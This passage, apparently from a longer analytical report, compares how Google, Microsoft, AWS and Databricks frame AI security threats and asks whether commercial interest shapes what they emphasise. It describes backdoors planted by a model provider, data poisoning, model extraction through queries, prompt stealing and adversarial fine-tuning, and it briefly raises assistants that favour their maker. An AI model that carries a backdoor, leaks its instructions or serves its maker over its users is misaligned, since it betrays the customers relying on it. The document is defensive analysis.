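Google covers backdoors without naming the provider as the attacker. In its entry on data poisoning, it explains that altering training data can create a backdoor, and it mentions "a malicious or compromised insider". In its entry on model source tampering, it describes backdoors built into the structure of a neural network, which can survive full retraining. Google also gives an example of malicious plugins that eavesdropped on people near smart speakers, so it recognises that a supplier of add-ons can be an attacker.

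This matters when the broker looks up who should act. Google assigns both data poisoning and source tampering to model creators. In the fraud example, the creator is the small company, so the attacker would be responsible for preventing the attack. The broker could control access to its copy of the model, but that would not remove the backdoor already in it.

Controls that a company runs itself, such as limiting who can change the training data, work against a dishonest employee because the employer wants them to. Google could reply that a dishonest employee is more likely than a wholly dishonest company, and that the same controls work against both. But if the owner is the attacker, the broker needs something outside the owner's control, such as a test by an independent specialist or a second model from another supplier to compare decisions. Records of where the training data came from would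 be of limited use, because the owner could write them himself.

Microsoft's newer taxonomy gets only a partial rating. It covers threats from suppliers of components such as plugins, but not from the company that sells the agent or its model.

### Stanford's Alpaca as an example of model extraction

Google gives a real example for most of the risks it lists. The example for model reverse engineering, Google's name for extraction, is Alpaca 7B, which a Stanford University team made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instruction-following examples.

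Google's one-sentence account omits that the Stanford team generated the 52,000 examples with a larger OpenAI model. That detail makes the example relevant, because Google describes the attack as collecting thousands of a model's answers and using them to build a copycat more cheaply than the original.

Alpaca was a much less exact copy than the one Tramèr and colleagues made of the credit-risk model on BigML. Its training examples mainly taught LLaMA to respond to instructions as the OpenAI model did. The Stanford researchers also published what they had done, which attackers don't usually do. Google lists their work as a real instance of the risk, though it doesn't call them attackers.

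Alpaca could also be an example of another entry in Google's list, unauthorised training data, which Google defines broadly enough to include data whose use breaks a contract. OpenAI's terms at the time prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A university's research model may not count as a competitor, but if it does, the Stanford team trained Alpaca on data it wasn't allowed to use for that purpose.

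The choice of entry changes who has to act. Google makes model creators responsible for unauthorised training data, and here that would be the Stanford team. It makes model consumers responsible for reverse engineering, and that would be any company whose application lets outsiders send too many queries. In both cases somebody trains a model on material without its owner's permission. Google's remedy is for the trainer to remove the material if it is a song or a book, but to limit access if it is a model's output.

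Google and Databricks both give security reasons to worry about model copying, but Databricks also cites "economic losses" and "eroded competitive advantage", which harm the model's owner. If someone copied the model behind the broker's email assistant, the broker might never notice. But a copy of a model trained on the broker's own claims could expose the broker's clients.

Most of Google's other examples also concern other companies. Eight of them name a company, a product or a university's model, including Spotify, Samsung, Meta's Llama, Hugging Face and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Google's own products appear in only one, about eavesdropping plugins that also affected Amazon's Alexa. The examples have to be public incidents, and Google may have had few of its own.

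### Depending on one provider

After a storm, hundreds of clients contact the broker about damaged roofs, and a power failure at the provider shuts down the model behind the broker's assistant. The broker can't use the system when it most needs it. This loss of availability is arguably a security failure, even though nobody attacked the system.

Google's closest entry is denial of ML service, in which someone's queries use up the system's resources. It includes "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. The remedy is to manage access to the application, which wouldn't help if the power failed, or if the provider raised its prices or withdrew the model.

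AWS covers the problem more directly by advising customers to plan for supplier outages. Bryan and colleagues mention technology outages and lock-in with one vendor in their entry on the loss of organisational knowledge. Both AWS and Microsoft sell services that customers depend on, so this row doesn't fit a simple rule that vendors omit the threats they create.

Databricks includes an entry for denial of service and warns about dependence on outside models. It advises companies to "minimize third-party dependencies for models and data where possible", and says that a company using an external model could give up the competitive advantage of its own data. One remedy it suggests is for companies to train their own models, which customers can do on Databricks. None of the 62 entry titles in version 2.0 of its framework concerns dependence on a data platform.

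Following this advice would reduce one of the broker's dependences and increase another. That could still be worthwhile, since Databricks runs on three clouds and the broker would control its own model. But the storm could also interrupt the platform, so the broker would need a way to handle claims without it, even if only by telephone and paper form.

### Published comparisons

Researchers have compared AI security frameworks in several papers, but mostly to show what a new framework adds. None of the comparisons described here rates the main vendor frameworks on which threats they cover.

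*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) comes closest in form. Its main table rates approaches from NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft, MITRE and others on eight dimensions, including whether they consider interfaces, deployment and supply chains. Microsoft's AI Security Risk Assessment, a guide to scoring risks, is rated "partial" on five of the eight. The paper's main criticism is that Microsoft's scoring rules are fixed and not in a form that software could run. The criticism is fair, but it concerns scoring, so the broker can't learn from it whether Microsoft left out a threat. The table also includes the paper's own proposal, so the dimensions may favour it.

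*STRIDE-AI* (2026) covers two vendors in a comparison of six approaches. It describes Google's SAIF as "architectural guidelines tied to proprietary infrastructure" and says Microsoft's red-team guidance relies heavily on proprietary tools. The description of SAIF seems mistaken, because a company can apply the framework's risks and controls on any cloud. It fits the separate product guide much better. The claim about Microsoft is too strong, since PyRIT, its best-known tool for this work, is open source. The comparison is a short review before the paper presents a new method, and it doesn't count threats.

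Other papers measure gaps in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) matched its own list of attacks to ATLAS and to NIST's taxonomy. It found five attacks missing from ATLAS:

- **Attribute inference:** working out a private fact about a person from a model.
- **Property inference:** learning something general about the training data, such as the share of records from one group.
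- **Prompt stealing:** recovering the instructions somebody gave a model.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning:** using further training to make a model behave harmfully.
- **Rowhammer:** disturbing a computer's memory chips so that stored values change, which can alter a model's weights.

The method is close to what a comparison of vendor frameworks would need, because it names each missing attack so that readers can check for it. Vendors' lists have some of the same gaps. Databricks put Rowhammer out of scope in version 2.0, but Microsoft covered the theft of an agent's instructions in 2026, under capability disclosure.

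Cisco, which also helps lead CoSAI, reviewed ATLAS before presenting its own framework. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of content safety, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and the coordination of agents. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. However, readers can be more confident that documented attacks can happen.

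*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searches a public database of AI incidents, the research literature and software repositories for threats that ATLAS doesn't include. Someone could test vendor frameworks similarly by checking whether each has categories for a set of real incidents. This would avoid the main weakness of comparing frameworks only with one another, which is that it can't reveal a threat they all leave out. For example, an agent's attack on an uninvolved company would have been easy to miss before July 2026.

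Some researchers use other threat catalogues as the standard and leave out vendors' frameworks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines which AI threats named insurance products cover, exclude or don't mention. It treats a small set of threat catalogues as authoritative. The set includes three OWASP lists and ATLAS, which had 84 attack techniques in November 2025, but no vendor's framework.

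These catalogues aren't fully independent of vendors, however. Microsoft had a part in the origins of ATLAS. Pete Bryan, who led the company's taxonomy for agents, writes in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* that its red team also helped shape OWASP's separate list for agents. Databricks drew on both OWASP and MITRE. A vendor's framework may agree with one of these lists because they share authors or sources, so agreement is weak evidence that the vendor has left nothing out.

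## Whether commercial interest explains the emphasis

Google's list of risks has no entry for a provider that attacks its own customers. Google may have left it out because Google is itself a provider, or because its security staff thought such attacks were rare. The list would look the same either way, so a critic who blames commercial interest needs an argument with several steps:

1. Publishers gain when readers worry about some threats more than others.
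2. That gain predicts a particular pattern of emphasis for each kind of company.
3. The published frameworks show the pattern.
4. Other explanations fit the frameworks less well.

### What publishers stand to gain

Vendors gain most obviously by selling remedies: a company that sells prompt filters benefits when potential customers worry about prompt injection. A framework can also help sales without naming a product. Anderson and Moore explain in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that most buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay extra for security and sellers have little reason to invest in it. When buyers can't judge the software themselves, a careful guide can make the publisher's products seem carefully made too.

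Such signals can be misleading. Anderson and Moore cite a finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those that one large vendor had certified. Dubious companies were more likely to buy a certificate than reputable ones were. Writing a guide is also much cheaper than building a secure product.

Companies also want to limit their liability. According to Anderson and Moore, systems are particularly likely to fail when the people guarding them aren't the ones who suffer from the failure. If a stranger uses a hidden instruction to steal the broker's client list, the clients lose their privacy and the broker may lose their business, but the model's seller loses little. If the seller had published a guide telling customers to defend against such instructions, it might argue that it had given the broker fair warning.

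Escaping liability doesn't always benefit a company, though. US banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that she was cheating. British banks mostly avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. A model seller that left its customers to deal with prompt injection could make the same mistake. The argument therefore has to be about what companies believe is in their interest, and those beliefs can be mistaken.

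A company that has paid to train a model also wants to protect it as property. In its entry on copying a model through queries, Google mentions "imitation products" before it mentions attacks on the original model. A vendor that advises customers to prevent copying is partly asking them to guard the vendor's own property.

### Influence over the rules

A framework might also help a vendor influence laws and standards. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and managing information, usually by withholding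 it, in 9.

Some of the experts' examples resemble vendor frameworks. The experts worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets its own safety rules, would set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. A think-tank executive in Europe was concerned about rules that moved requirements from model developers to the companies that deploy the models. Google shifts responsibility in the same direction by making consumers alone responsible for rogue actions.

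The interviews are stronger evidence that companies want to influence rules than that they choose the entries in a threat list to do so. Wei and colleagues didn't select the experts at random, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts also didn't think that industry had already captured US policy on these models, that is, bent it to serve companies at the public's expense.

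*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At the same length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, which is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with evidence. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but other groups cited their own material at rates that weren't reliably lower.

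However, the method could miss a vendor's framework. Tran and colleagues removed reports attached to comments, and they say their measure of self-citation works less well for websites than for research papers. Businesses cited websites far more than any other kind of source. If AWS linked to its own scoping matrix in a comment, their measure might miss the self-citation.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion from news articles. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, they counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and influence over how people describe and understand AI was among the most common kinds. News coverage probably overrepresents conflicts and scandals, so the count is better evidence that this influence takes many forms than of how often companies succeed.

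Legal and policy writers disagree about what the companies want. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know little about technology turn to dominant companies for expertise, and that these companies "are not disinterested". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and most worried about rules that were too weak. So if vendors use frameworks to influence regulation, they are more likely trying to keep their own duties light than to shut out rivals.

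### What each kind of company should stress

If commercial interest drives the emphasis, companies that sell different things should write different frameworks:

| What the company sells | Threats it should stress | Who it should ask to act | What it should say little about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Theft and copying of models; misuse by users | Customers, who connect the models to tools | Its use of customers' data; unlicensed training data |
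| Cloud computing | Stolen passwords, wrong settings, leaks of stored data | Customers, through the provider's own services | Outages, the difficulty of leaving, its own staff |
| Chips | Attacks that hardware can block; dependence on other companies' services | Anyone who could run AI on their own machines | Flaws in hardware; misuse of models that anyone can download |
| Security products | Attacks that are new or hard to detect | Security teams, with tools they can buy | Free remedies, such as not letting the assistant send email |

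Predictions like these are easy to fit to frameworks that have already been published. In a stricter test, people who hadn't read the frameworks would write the predictions.

The predictions are also less clear for a company with several businesses. Google sells models, cloud computing and security services. Its security business would benefit if customers thought prompt injection was a serious unsolved problem, but some of those customers might then decide not to buy a model. A critic could therefore attribute Google's choice to commercial interest whether or not it stressed prompt injection, so neither choice would be evidence for that explanation.

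The last column is the best test because a company has little to gain from publicising its own faults. If most vendors avoided those subjects, commercial interest would be a natural explanation.

### How well the frameworks fit

The recommended remedies fit the commercial explanation best. AWS names its own products at every step of its worked example, and Databricks describes how to carry out all 73 of its controls on its own platform. The division of duties between vendor and customer also fits in places. For instance, AWS makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in applications they build on its Bedrock service.

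Commercial interest doesn't explain the lists of threats nearly as well. Google lists unlicensed training data and the excessive handling of user data, and makes model creators alone responsible for both. It also counts models derived from user data as user data, so the second entry would cover a model seller that trained on its customers' questions without permission. AWS tells customers to plan for outages, and Microsoft's taxonomy for agents mentions dependence on one vendor. Companies guided by commercial interest would be expected to avoid these subjects.

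Commercial interest could explain one omission. None of Google's 15 risks describes an assistant that favours the company that made it. Adam Shostack raised a similar problem when he asked whose interests an agent would serve when buying a ticket. A company that sells assistants has an obvious reason not to mention this, but Google may also have considered it a consumer protection issue rather than a security one.

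There is less evidence about chip makers and security vendors. NVIDIA argues that defenders need models they can run on their own computers, as commercial interest would predict for a chip maker, but it made that argument when launching an alliance, not in a list of threats. Cisco's complaint that MITRE's catalogue relies on documented attacks fits the prediction that a security vendor will stress new attacks, but defenders have to think about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

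### Statements against interest

People usually give more weight to a statement that hurts the person making it. Vendors' frameworks contain several such statements, but some of them hurt the vendor very little.

Siva Kumar and colleagues used Microsoft's own chatbot Tay as an example of data poisoning. The public had known about Tay for three years by then, so Microsoft had nothing left to hide, and calling the case poisoning makes Microsoft look like the victim of an attack. Only one of Google's examples involves its own products, the Google Home devices, and it also names Amazon's Alexa. Both companies could have chosen examples that didn't involve them, so these choices are weak evidence against the view that commercial interest explains the emphasis.

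In the entry on supply chain attacks in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether websites that host models fail in their duty of care if they don't check the models for tampering, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses a tampered model is liable for the harm to customers. Their example of a model that other developers download and adapt is ResNet, which came from Microsoft. A company that only wanted to limit its liability would be unlikely to put these questions to lawyers and policymakers. The questions may have been the Harvard co-authors' idea, but Microsoft still published the document.

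Microsoft's 2026 report on the failures of human approval probably went most against its publisher's commercial interest, because Microsoft sells AI assistants and, without the report, outsiders couldn't have known what its red team had found. However, Microsoft also sells security products, and worried customers might buy more of those.

### Other explanations for the emphasis

Vendors may simply assign each duty to whoever controls that part of the system. Anderson and Moore note that legal theorists have long wanted liability to fall on the party that can best manage the risk. Control explains why Google makes creators responsible for poisoned training data and consumers responsible for rogue actions, since the consumer decides which tools an agent can use. For the risks that Google assigns to creators alone, control explains the choice better than commercial interest does.

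Who has control over a model doesn't explain why Google labels consumers alone as responsible for preventing the copying of models, because a seller that serves its own model also has to limit queries to it. Commercial interest could explain the label, but Google may have copied it from the only control it lists for this risk, which it assigns to consumers, without thinking about sellers. Denial of service has the same control and the same label.

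The writers' expertise is harder to separate from their employer's interest, because companies tend to sell what they know about. Cloud engineers write about permissions because they work on them every day. Databricks left adversarial examples out of version 2.0 of its framework, although its engineers presumably knew about them. The company may have had no product to sell that defends against them, or its customers may rarely use AI for tasks such as recognising stop signs.

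Documents from the same company can differ so much because they are written for different readers. Curry and Beanish listed Google's products for its cloud customers. But they describe the controls in SAIF itself, which Google wrote for a wider audience, as "technology-agnostic". Google had much the same commercial interests when it published SAIF's controls and the product guide, so those interests alone can't explain the difference.

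But commercial interest could still affect a framework through the choice of reader, which is a business decision. Vendors mostly write for potential customers, so a guide could leave out harm to third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face, without anyone intending to hide it.

Publication date explains some of the biggest gaps, such as the absence of prompt injection from the 2019 taxonomy, but it can't explain differences between frameworks from the same year. In 2023, for example, Google organised its advice around a company's security programme, while AWS organised its around who owns the model and the data.

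Anderson and Moore argue that platform vendors commonly ignore security while building a market and later add too much of it to lock customers in. Frameworks have changed in a way that fits this pattern. Google went from six general pieces of advice in 2023 to a product guide with 93 entries, and AWS went from a matrix to a framework full of its own services. But many of the products didn't exist in 2023, and customers may have asked for more detail as they began to use AI for serious work.

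Commercial interest therefore explains the frameworks' choice of remedies fairly well but their choice of threats poorly. Even for the remedies, a vendor's commercial interest is hard to separate from the needs of customers who have already bought its platform.

### Evidence from medical research

Medicine provides better evidence on whether a sponsor's interests affect what researchers report, because it has thousands of comparable studies and most include a funding disclosure.

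A 2017 review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, its results were similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes one of those earlier reviews, based on 48 papers. That review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

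Results can also differ between trials that industry funds alone and those it funds only in part. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that industry paid for alone (92%), and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high when industry was the only funder (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). This doesn't prove that the companies distorted anything, since they may prefer to pay alone for the trials they expect to succeed.

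These studies show that a sponsor's interests can be associated with different conclusions even in a field with strict methods, but the findings don't apply directly to threat lists. A trial tests whether a treatment works, and another trial can check the result. A framework is advice about what to worry about, and its selection of threats can mislead even if every entry is accurate.

A study of the food industry is a closer parallel. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by food companies and found that about 40% dealt with a lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10% with highly processed food. People need exercise, so each project could have been sound, but someone who read them all might underestimate the effect of diet. A cloud provider's guide with ten accurate entries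 on passwords and none on outages could mislead the broker in the same way.

However, the food study doesn't show what the researchers would have studied without the companies' money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes a disagreement about whether links with industry significantly skew research agendas. It also says that surveys and interviews may miss the effect, because researchers may not notice outside influences on their choices. The same could be true of a security engineer who sincerely believes that her employer's product solves the most important problem.

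A vendor's framework has the company's name on the cover, so readers can allow for bias more easily than a doctor reading an industry-funded drug trial. Of the 192 trials examined in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, 95 disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those 95 explained what the sponsor had done. But the vendor's employees write the whole framework, which gives the company more control over it than a sponsor usually has over a university's research.

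### Tests that could decide

Researchers could compare sellers with opposed interests, as they have with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's statin, even against competing statins. Rival drugs can't all be the best value for the same patients, so at least some of the conclusions must have depended on who paid or on what the sponsors chose to compare.

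Comparing Databricks with companies that sell hosted models would help test whether commercial interest explains the emphasis. Databricks sells tools for training models and already warns about dependence on outside models, while the hosted-model sellers would prefer customers to rent theirs. If those sellers mostly ignored that danger and warned about the difficulty of training a model, commercial interest would be a good explanation, because both kinds of company understand both dangers. The explanation would be weaker if both kinds covered the two dangers about equally.

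Comparing a framework before and after it passes to a coalition would also help. Researchers could do this for SAIF using the public record of changes to the CoSAI Risk Map since Google donated its data. If Google's interests had shaped the original labels, other members would have a reason to change the ones that favoured Google, such as the label on rogue actions. To reduce bias, researchers could ask people to judge which companies each change helped without telling them who had proposed it. A lack of changes would be harder to interpret, because most of CoSAI's sponsors sell technology and may share Google's interests.

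The most direct test would be to compare a vendor's internal documents with what it publishes. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* says researchers could examine how tobacco companies influenced science only because millions of pages of internal documents had become public. *The 'snowball effect'* explains that US court cases in the 1990s made those documents public.

Google says SAIF is a public version of the framework it uses internally, so there should be an internal version to compare it with. Companies have good reasons to keep parts of such documents secret, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, but an independent reviewer could read both versions and publish only the kinds of threat that the public one leaves out. If the internal version listed dishonest providers as a threat, for instance, Google would have to explain why its customers didn't need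 to know about it. If neither version did, the reviewer would still have to find out whether Google's staff had considered the threat and rejected it, or had never thought of their own company as a possible attacker.
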